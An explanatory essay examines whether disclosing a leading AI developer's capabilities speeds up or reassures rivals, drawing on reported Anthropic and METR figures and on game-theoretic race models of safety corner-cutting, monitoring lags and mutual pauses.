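# Whether disclosing a leading AI project's capabilities accelerates rivals or reassures them

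## What can be disclosed, to whom, and the two opposed arguments

Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the governments that fund or regulate them, regularly decide how much to reveal about what those systems can do. People who study competition in AI disagree about how this affects rivals. Some expect a rival that learns of an achievement to work harder to match or steal it, while others expect a rival that can see what the leader has to stop preparing for something worse. Both effects matter for safety, because a developer in a hurry can skimp on precautions and a government that fears a foreign project may try to sabotage it. In this debate, a disclosure is any deliberate release of information about an AI project, and the leading project is the company or state programme whose systems are the most capable at the time.

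On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj reported these figures in *AI is now building AI*. Leading means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

A competing laboratory could learn from this number that a model can do such work inside a real company, and roughly how much of it, but almost nothing about how Anthropic had got there. It also could not check the figure, for which Claude itself had rated about 15,000 tasks, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Some of the news may have been old, because OpenAI, a rival American developer, had posted its own update on automating research earlier that month, as Ghaffary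 noted in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### Five things a developer can disclose

The least a developer can disclose is a feasibility signal, which reveals that a capability is possible but not how to achieve it. This is valuable to a rival with a limited budget, who no longer has to wonder whether a whole line of research is a dead end, but useless to a rival who was already sure the capability was possible.

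Disclosing the level a project has reached lets a rival measure the gap between them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, supplied such a figure in November 2026 after about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. How a rival would respond to such a disclosure is not obvious. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a game-theoretic model in which competitors compete less intensely if they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety to win if they discover that they are close.

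Developers guard their methods most closely. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic itself thus chose to separate the level of its capabilities, which could be disclosed, from the methods behind them. The public version still gives some information about method. In it, METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model), and thinks most of it probably came from using AI to do research. A rival can learn from this roughly where to invest, but does not learn any specific technique.

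A project's resources are its computing power, staff and money, and a rival who knows them can forecast what the project will be able to do later. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that if a company reveals a large shift of computing power towards in-house use of its models, competitors could feel compelled to speed up their own AI research. They suggest disclosing normalised or summary figures instead, and reporting confidentially where a summary is not enough.

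Finally, a project can disclose its intentions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next flagship model, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. A rival deciding whether it must race would very much like to know a leader's plans, but plans are easy to change and harder to check than anything else the leader could disclose.

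### Who receives it, and whether they can check it

A developer can disclose its capabilities to the public, a rival, or an inspector. Public disclosure reaches every rival too. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported the September figure on the American outlet Engadget at 22:30 Greenwich time, and IT之家 published it in Chinese about fifty minutes later. A private message to one rival, between companies or between governments, would at least keep the information from the others.

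An inspector can examine a project's methods and publish only its level of capability. METR did this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. A company can also give different audiences different versions of the same report. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 estimated that AI had sped up the company's research by a factor of somewhat less than 2. METR also read a confidential edition, which was more hedged and called it plausible that the overall figure was above 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two editions and adds that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators.

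Disclosures come in three grades of credibility: statement, demonstration and verification. Statements are easy to make, so readers discount them. When Anthropic published an essay in June 2026 about AI speeding up its research, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a "bait and switch", according to Tom's Hardware. In his view, the company had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. Some statements carry a penalty for lying. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blogger at Tech Trenches asked how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the company's reported pretraining delay had happened, since no outsider had seen the original date. He still believed that something had been delayed, because the company had also mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

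A demonstration, such as a released model that a rival can use, proves that an ability exists. It cannot prove that a greater one does not, because the developer may have a better model in reserve. Anthropic had such models. METR's assessment covered unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026, and these were behind much of the acceleration, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Showing an ability is therefore enough to spur a rival, but reassuring one usually requires showing what the leader cannot do, which a product launch cannot establish.

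Verification means checking a statement by means that the party making it does not control. METR's work partly meets that definition. METR reached its own conclusions and corrected Anthropic in public, finding that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a May 2026 review, METR staff had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. But Anthropic supplied the data, withheld a few items as too sensitive, and decided what METR could print. A foreign government would also have to trust METR, which it is not obliged to do.

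### Companies and states as rivals

Rival companies and rival states can respond to the same news in different ways. A company, which answers to customers, shareholders and courts, can hire, raise money, shift computing power between projects, or imitate a product it can buy. A state can spend without expecting a return, have an intelligence service steal the work, and at the extreme use force or sabotage against a project before it makes the other side stronger, which theorists call preventive attack.

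Reassurance can therefore achieve more when the rival is a state, because a reassured state can stand down its military as well as slow its AI development. A company can only slow its development, and it may be racing for profit, in which case learning that the leader is harmless changes little. The acceleration argument applies to both, though theft by a state is probably harder to stop than theft by a company.

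In practice, competition between companies overlaps with competition between states. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a real pause in AI development would need companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, as CNA reported in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). A disclosure by an American firm can therefore draw two reactions in China, one from a firm that wants the customers and one from a government that worries about its security.

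### The argument that disclosure accelerates rivals

Set out in full, the argument needs four premises.

1. The rival did not already know what the leader disclosed.
2. The rival now believes that the feat is possible, or that it can close the gap.
3. The rival has resources to add, or a way to steal the work.
4. The rival uses them, and so moves faster than it would have otherwise.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, relied on a similar argument when he defended the redactions in METR's report. He wrote that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also called the material commercially sensitive, so a company unconcerned with safety might have made the same redactions. Charnock and colleagues share the worry about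 published computing figures but expect greater transparency to have a minimal effect on racing. McCandlish and Charnock's group are well placed to make these predictions, but neither offers a case of a rival that sped up.

Each premise can fail on its own. A rival whose staff had already measured the same effect in their own laboratory learns nothing from the disclosure. A research director who agreed with Marcus would not have believed there was an achievement to match, and one who did believe it might have concluded that the leader was too far ahead to catch. A company that already spends all the money it can raise and buys every chip it can get has no more resources to add. It can only move people between lines of research, which may not help. Good security prevents theft, and Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters for that reason, according to UA.News. A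 rival that could speed up may also decide against it because its customers are satisfied or its own safety staff object.

The argument needs all four premises, so it is less probable than any one of them. If, for illustration, each had an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would have about a 41 per cent chance of holding (0.8⁴). People who find every step plausible are often more confident in the whole argument than they should be.

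### The argument that disclosure reassures them

A rival is reassured when it lowers its estimate of the threat, which gives it less reason to race or attack. The argument that disclosure reassures rivals starts from worst-case planning, in which a rival that does not know the leader's real capability acts on the most dangerous one the leader might have. This argument also has four premises.

1. The rival feared something worse than the truth.
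2. The rival believes the disclosure.
3. The truth is mild enough that the rival can live with it.
4. The rival acts on its new estimate.

Candour backfires when the truth is worse than a rival expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. For a rival with similar expectations, METR's figure of about 2 was bad news, and it was more reliable than a company's own claim.

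A leader who wants to reassure rivals is hard to believe, because it has a motive to understate its capabilities. After METR's correction of the August report, a cautious reader would add a margin to Anthropic's next public estimate. The truth must also be tolerable to rivals. A government that feared a tenfold speed-up and learns of a fivefold one may still feel that it has to act. Even when fears fade, ministries and companies do not always cancel the contracts they signed and the data centres they started building because of them.

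Disclosure can accelerate and reassure the same rival at once if that rival has both a best guess and a worst case it plans for. If it has only a single guess, just one of the arguments can apply, because the truth lies either above the guess or below it. Suppose that analysts in some ministry thought Anthropic was most likely improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate, but could not rule out 10 times and planned for that. If they believed METR, their best guess rose to about 2 and their worst case fell to perhaps 3 or 4. The ministry's research institutes now have a reason to hurry, and its defence planners have a reason to relax.

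### What the rival would have learned anyway

Testing either argument means comparing what a rival did with what it would have done had the leader kept quiet, which nobody can observe. This counterfactual problem is the main difficulty with all the evidence on the subject, and much of it lies in estimating when the rival would have learned the same thing anyway. If a leader reveals a result in September that the rival's own researchers would have found in December, the rival learns it three months early. Those months can still matter a great deal if the rival uses them to commit to a data centre or an attack.

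Rivals may have been unable to tell from outside how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. In its June essay, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic maintained that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect real automation. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump, but evidence from the unreleased models ruled this out.

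A rival laboratory is better placed than an ordinary outsider, because it runs similar models on similar work and can survey its own engineers. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, according to Tom's Hardware. People at Google or OpenAI could have made a fair guess at Anthropic's position from their own. A defence ministry without a leading laboratory could not, so the same disclosure may be redundant for a rival laboratory but shock the ministry.

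Even people who read only public material reacted to the November figure in very different ways. Mowshowitz was not surprised by it, and reports that many others now expected powerful AI sooner. By then Anthropic had published its August estimate of less than 2, the September index, and, six weeks before METR's report, an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for a new model. Anyone who had followed all of these needed to revise their expectations only slightly, so METR's report should not be credited with the whole change.

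The order of events is a poor guide too. OpenAI's leaders published their own statement on limiting superintelligence a few hours after Amodei's November essay. They may have been answering him, but a few hours is little time to write a policy, so the two companies may have been drafting in parallel. The September index came out five days after Amodei had called for a slower pace, while the company was preparing to sell shares, so a rival that changed course that autumn had several things to react to.

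Acceleration is also easier for outsiders to observe than reassurance. A rival that speeds up eventually releases a model that everyone can see. The effects of reassurance are things that did not happen, such as a programme the rival did not fund or a sabotage operation it never ordered, and the rival has little reason to announce them. A count of visible reactions will therefore favour the acceleration argument even if reassurance is just as common. The best evidence would be a rival's internal records from before and after the disclosure, showing what it believed and what it had already decided to build. Companies and governments seldom release such records while they are still competing.

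## What race models say rivals do when they learn where each stands

Formal models don't need internal records, which are scarce. The modeller specifies what each rival wants and knows, then calculates and compares its best choices with and without the disclosure. This provides a counterfactual, but it is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

Two groups of researchers have modelled whether racing teams behave more dangerously when they know one another's capabilities, and they partly disagree. In both models, the danger is that a competitor skimps on precautions to win and causes a disaster that harms everyone. Neither model includes how soon the technology arrives.

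### A race that the more capable team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins.

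The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

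Suppose two teams with full enmity (e = 1) both know that one is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win the race by choosing just under 0.4, which would give it nearly a 40 per cent chance of success instead of none. The leader therefore has to choose a lower level, and the laggard can keep undercutting it until the leader's safety is down to 0.1. At that point the laggard could win only by abandoning every precaution, which guarantees a disaster, so it has no reason to try. The leader then wins the race with a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

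If the leader is ahead by 0.8 instead, it can stop cutting safety at 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If each team instead knows only its own capability, two teams with full enmity each set their safety level at half their capability, because a stronger team is more likely to be ahead and can be more careful. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. Under secrecy, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.95, and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. If both teams know the gap is 0.1, the chance rises to 90 per cent. But if the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.2, disclosure lowers the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to 20 per cent.

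So disclosure can be disastrous or helpful, depending on the gap it reveals. It raises the danger whenever the weaker team has more than half the leader's capability. If capabilities run from 0 to 2, this is true of exactly half of all races, but disclosure still raises the average chance of disaster from 33 per cent under secrecy to 42 per cent. The harm outweighs the benefit because a leader that knows its lead is 1 already takes full precautions, so learning that the lead is even larger makes nobody safer.

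The safest case in the model is when no team knows even its own capability. With the same numbers, neither team cuts safety, because each has an even chance of winning and would lose as much from a cut as it gained.

Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know, but they note in the body of the paper that disclosure can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners. With two teams, enmity (e) of 0.5 and a relative importance of capability (μ) of 1, their formulas give a 42 per cent chance of disaster if capabilities are public and 56 per cent if each team knows only its own.

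The effect of disclosure also depends on the number of teams. With five teams, full enmity and capabilities from 0 to 2, disclosure raises the chance of disaster only from about 66.7 per cent to 67.2 per cent. The increase is small because, in such a crowded race, each team already assumes that somebody is close behind it. If several AI companies are near the front, the two-team version probably exaggerates how much harm a disclosure can do.

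### When the weaker side can get lucky

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, objected to the assumption that the team with the highest score wins for certain. Research involves luck, and a weaker project sometimes finds the answer first. Their model has two states, each with a capability x and a safety level s, and a state's performance is k = x − s. The chance that state i beats state j is

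e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and no longer stands for enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. As m grows without limit, the better performer wins for certain and the earlier model returns.

Suppose the loser gets nothing, so a state's expected payoff is its safety multiplied by its chance of winning. Two equal states that take every precaution each win half the time and get 0.50. When m = 2, a state that cuts its safety to 0.7 while its rival does not raises its chance of winning to about 65 per cent, but its payoff falls to about 0.45. When m = 10, the same cut raises its chance of winning to about 95 per cent and its payoff to about 0.67.

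The other rival now has about a 5 per cent chance of winning, so it cuts safety too. Once both have reached a safety level of 2/m (0.2 when m = 10), neither can gain from a further change. Each still wins half the time, but four in five wins end in disaster, so each rival's expected payoff is only 0.10. Both would have been better off if neither had started cutting.

If one state is a full unit ahead at m = 10 and both choose full safety, the leader wins 99.995 per cent of the time and gains nothing by cutting safety. The laggard has almost nothing to lose, so it does better by gambling on low safety, and the leader has to give up a little safety in response. The table shows the outcome when the rivals know each other's capabilities, again assuming that the loser gets nothing.

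| Decisiveness (m) | Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | One unit | 1.00 | 0.64 | 8% |
| 10 | None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 10 | One unit | 0.90 | 0.11 | 18% |

A wide gap is much safer than a close contest in the decisive race, but slightly more dangerous in the less decisive one, because the trailing project cuts corners on safety and still wins about a fifth of the time.

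A wide gap is safe in this model because the leader has room to be careful and usually wins. The laggard keeps racing and takes very few precautions, whereas economists who study innovation have long argued that a laggard who sees a wide gap becomes discouraged and tries less hard. The result is less reassuring if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing a dangerous system during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to cover this and found that the overall risk rises as the loser's share of it grows.

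### Public and private knowledge compared

Emery-Xu and colleagues solved their model for three cases: neither state knows any capability, including its own ("unknown"); each knows only its own ("private"); and each knows both ("public"). They found public knowledge less risky than private knowledge except when decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44 and the loser keeps a tenth of the value of a rival's success, disclosure makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6.

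When luck plays a slightly larger role in the race, the risk falls faster if rivals know each other's positions than if they don't. Under public knowledge, most of the risk comes from rivals who know they are nearly level. They cut corners because a small edge will decide the race, and they quickly become careful again when it no longer does. Under private knowledge, much of the risk comes from weak states that suspect they are behind. A slightly larger role for luck does not change their position much, so they remain careless for longer, and luck sometimes lets them win.

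Whether disclosure helps therefore depends heavily on m, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that it is hard to quantify. They expect it to be low in a new field, where researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Developers who can predict fairly well what they will gain from more computing power are probably nearer the high end. But two companies selling similar models can both profit, so the loser of a commercial race keeps much more than a tenth of the prize. That lowers enmity, which makes everyone more careful.

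The race is always at least as safe in the unknown case as under private knowledge, so learning one's own capability does not reduce the danger and can increase it. Feasibility signals may therefore make the race more dangerous. A state in the unknown case does not know whether its resources produce any progress at all. If a leader demonstrates that a line of research works, a rival that had been following the same line may learn about its own capability as well as the leader's.

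The paper's historical examples are weaker than its mathematics. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, assembling the first in 1979, and its rivals did not start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this to show the advantage of hiding a small lead. They also cite Argentina and Brazil, which have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but do not, as laggards made cautious by public knowledge of a wide gap. But Argentina and Brazil are staying out of the race, which no state in the model can do. Neither example measures how much safety anyone gave up, which is what the model predicts.

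### A laggard within reach

In the models so far, rivals choose only once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states decide repeatedly whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A laggard waits if it is very weak or only moderately hostile to the leader. If it is highly hostile and fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. The shared risk falls if such a laggard catches up.

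This suggests that neck-and-neck races are not the only dangerous ones. The most dangerous thing for a hostile rival to learn may be that it is losing but could still win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports tentative evidence of a similar pattern in people. Participants tended to choose unsafe development more often when they were behind, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

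A developer deciding whether to publish would therefore want to know how far behind its rival is, how much the rival minds losing, and whether the rival could still win by cutting corners. The developer may have a rough idea of the gap, but it is probably guessing about the other two.

### What rivals in these models cannot do

Both main models fix each side's capability before the race begins. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to increase their military budgets much. The assumption is harder to defend for companies, which can add resources within months and would most plausibly respond to a leader's announcement that way. The models omit this response, as well as the possibility that a rival sees a wide gap, cancels its project and spends the money on something else. They therefore miss some of the acceleration and some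 of the reassurance that disclosure might cause, and there is no reason to expect these omissions to cancel out.

Another serious limitation is that each team chooses its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that a static race like that of Armstrong and his co-authors leaves out observing and coordinating with a rival. A team cannot slow down, see whether the other team does the same, and speed up again if it does not. Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to watch each other and stop, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay before a firm's internal capabilities become visible. Knowing where a rival stands may be useful when teams can respond to each other, even though it is dangerous when they choose only once.

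The public case also assumes that both sides know the true capabilities exactly and that each knows the other knows. Real disclosures are much vaguer. A rival reading METR's estimated range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's speed-up could conclude that it was nearly level or too far behind to catch up. A model in which everyone knows the gap is 0.1 is little help in predicting what that rival would do.

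These models also leave out lying, though a leader would have good reason to exaggerate its capabilities. If a laggard with full enmity believes that the gap is 0.8 when it is 0.1, it may give up trying to undercut the leader, who can then win while taking far more precautions. A government trying to calm a frightened neighbour has the opposite motive, to understate its capabilities. A rival who does not know which motive is at work cannot tell whether a public claim is too high or too low.

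Both models fix in advance who knows what, but a real leader can choose whether to disclose the gap, so silence would be informative too. Suppose leaders know the gap and publish only when it is wide, because revealing a narrow one would lead both sides to cut corners. A rival who understood this would take silence as a sign that the race was close, and might cut corners anyway. Silence hides a narrow lead only if the rival can think of another reason for the silence, such as a general policy of secrecy.

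The model also assumes that decisiveness is fixed and known to both sides, but a disclosure could change a rival's estimate of it. If a leader shows that spending more on a particular method reliably produces better models, the rival learns that extra effort is likely to bring results, whatever it learns about the gap. The model implies that this should usually make the rival less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest further work on private beliefs about decisiveness, and note that a state which thinks its rival considers the race decisive might cut corners even if it doesn't consider the race decisive itself.

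The models also leave out worst-case planning, an omission that matters most to the reassurance argument. In them, a state that does not know its rival's capability weights each possibility by its probability instead of planning for the worst one. Disclosure is supposed to stop worst-case planning, so a model that leaves it out probably undervalues disclosure between governments that fear each other. The omission matters less for companies, which seldom have to plan for a competitor's surprise attack.

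There is a little evidence against the earlier model. In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues say its prediction fails because leading AI laboratories regularly publish results about their capabilities and still invest significantly in safety. But a laboratory may invest in safety because its customers or staff insist on it, in which case the investment would not be evidence about decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs, which seems right given how much the answer depends on m.

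### Openness about methods, capabilities and goals

In every case above, the rival learns how capable the leader is but nothing about the leader's methods. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers disclosure of capabilities and disclosure of methods separately. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who developed the earlier model with two co-authors, works through the considerations in prose here and calls his conclusions tentative.

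Openness about science and source code worries Bostrom most, because it makes the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can build something near the state of the art. A leader in a close race cannot easily pause. Bostrom imagines a safety method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of an AI system is finished. A leader a year ahead could do the work, but one only a month ahead would have to give up either the safety method or the lead. That second leader would face the same choice over a precaution that makes the system run a hundred times more slowly.

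In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, disclosing capabilities only reveals the gap between teams, whereas sharing methods would shrink it. If two teams with full enmity know that the gap is 0.8, and the laggard copies enough to reduce it to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 90 per cent. A developer can avoid this by publishing a result without the method, provided rivals cannot work out the method from the result.

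Sharing can be part of a bargain, however. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact is self-enforcing under some conditions, so whether copying reduces safety depends on what the laggard gives up in exchange.

Bostrom finds the effects of openness about capabilities mixed. Openness lets governments and the public prepare, and it could lead to more investment in controlling AI if people see that the risk is near. It also helps a government see when and where it would have to step in to take over a leading project. But he also cites the earlier model's result that transparency about capabilities can worsen a race even if it "reveals no information that helps AI design". He gives that result about the right weight, mentioning it only in a footnote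 and attributing it to "one simple model".

He is more favourable to openness about goals. A competitor who expects to share in the benefits of a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to prevent it. In the model's terms, knowing a leader's goals can reduce enmity. With a known gap of 0.5, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero. This benefit is larger than that of secrecy about capabilities in most of the cases worked above, and the leader keeps all of its technical advantage.

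Rivals may doubt a leader's stated goals because anyone can announce generous ones. Bostrom notes that a reversible policy of openness does not credibly commit a developer to sharing the benefits of advanced AI. A published mission statement is at least as easy to reverse. Bostrom suggests that developers own shares in one another or set up joint research ventures. A rival that owns part of the leader gains from the leader's success even if it distrusts the leader's statements.

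## Why mutual restraint depends on seeing the rival's progress

A company with no stake in its rival's success may still hold back if it can see the rival holding back too. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but called an enforceable agreement "very hard". Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes the coordination hard.

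### How long a firm can hide a sprint

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026 by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, whatever the firms do. A disaster is possible only when either firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. It can then strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

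Pacing means that both firms advance at exactly the speed of safety research. Whether they can sustain it depends on the hazard, λ, the chance per unit of time that a disaster strikes once capability has outrun safety. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), each firm does better by racing, and no threat from its rival changes that. At intermediate hazards, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races from the start.

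The firms can then no longer see each other's unreleased models. A new model becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create danger, only after a monitoring lag of length L. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore races for a period L while its rival keeps pacing. The rival starts racing too when it finds out, but by then the first firm leads by (1 − g)L, and the rival can never close that gap because both are now at top speed.

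The paper's fourth proposition compares this secret sprint with honest pacing. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than a critical value, L\*. When the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the top of that range, pacing can survive any lag because the danger alone deters a sprint.

The following arithmetic applies the paper's formula to made-up values and does not come from the paper. Let α be 0.5, β 0.3, g 0.5 and the rate at which firms discount future profits 0.3. Pacing forever is then worth 5 times a firm's initial profit per unit of time. If the hazard is a constant 0.15, a secret sprint is worth

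10 − 6e^(−0.1L)

Sprinting is worth about 4.6 to the firm at a lag of 1, so it keeps pacing, but the value rises to about 5.6 at a lag of 3, so it cheats. The two options are equal in value at a lag of about 1.8, or about 4.6 if the hazard is 0.20.

| Hazard (λ) | Value of open racing (pacing is worth 5) | Longest lag at which pacing survives (L\*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | Pacing fails at any lag |
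| 0.10 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.24 | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.25 or more | 2.9 or less | Pacing can survive any lag |

Seeing a rival's progress makes a difference only at the middle hazard values in the table. Two firms that estimate the hazard at 0.05 will race even if each can watch the other's laboratory in real time. At 0.15, shortening the lag from 3 to 1 makes an unstable arrangement stable. The more dangerous the firms think the technology is, the less they need to see of each other's progress to hold back, so evidence about danger might encourage restraint more than evidence about progress.

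Faster safety research also reduces firms' need to see each other's progress. If g were 0.75 in the same example, the upper limit would fall to 0.125, and two firms facing a hazard of 0.15 could keep pacing no matter how long the lag was.

For disclosure to support mutual restraint, each firm must continually learn how capable the other's internal systems are before they are released. It does not need to know the other's methods, and the public does not need to know anything. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing themselves to such disclosure, for instance through an evaluator embedded in the company. Even then, restraint isn't assured. Joint racing remains an equilibrium however long or short the lag in seeing the other's progress, because if each firm expects the other to race, both will race even with perfect information.

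I would not lean on the exact form of the lag, though.

 

This version assumes that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release, but Anthropic's unreleased models were already doing research inside the company. A secret model that speeds up research would give a cheating firm a bigger lead for the same lag, which makes cheating more tempting, but it would also be dangerous sooner, which makes cheating less tempting. This version also assumes that firms know each other's capability exactly. A firm relying on an estimate as wide as METR's range of 1.3 to 3 might mistake an honest rival for a cheat and start the race itself.

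### Waiting for the other firm to stop first

*Racing to Ruin*, published in July 2026, uses harsher rules. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never restart. The danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and knows that the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. At that point, further progress would be too dangerous even for a firm that expected its rival to stand still.

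Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news about a rival arrives late. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and is still exposed to any disaster the rival might cause in the meantime. If the news is slow enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster strikes becomes self-enforcing. In their numerical example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, although the average wait for a disaster is only one unit. Because stopping together is worth about eight and a half times as much as racing forever, even very poor visibility is enough to rule out endless racing between firms that trust each other's good sense.

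Trusting firms need much less visibility into each other's progress to show restraint than distrustful firms do. Suppose some rivals would never stop, whatever they saw, and each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. The table gives the expected value of each action, calculated from the paper's formulas and example values.

| Average delay in the news | Both stop at once if rational | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever |
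|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 4, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop today does best to stop today too. With a delay of 1, it does better to keep racing until it has confirmed that the rival has stopped, because it loses less during the shorter wait. But its rival reasons the same way, and stopping first is worth less than racing forever, so both firms keep racing. Stopping first becomes the better choice only when the delay falls to about 0.56.

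Better monitoring can thus undermine restraint at first and restore it only as monitoring improves further. In the example, this happens only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between roughly 7 and 12 per cent. If each firm puts that chance at 50 per cent, stopping first is worthwhile whenever the average delay is under about 7 units, so faster news does not undermine restraint. The result is more worrying for hostile governments than for companies whose chief executives say publicly that they would like to stop.

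For firms at the 8 per cent level, fast news also only weakly guarantees restraint. Under the paper's bound, two rational firms could still race forever up to 90 per cent of the time with a delay of 0.5, and up to 30 per cent of the time with instant news.

### A pause in which the time to respond runs out

Seeing a rival cheat is useful only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop capability research for 36 months while safety research continues. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly broke the agreement on the first day, it would take 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped, and the leader would have those 12 months to respond.

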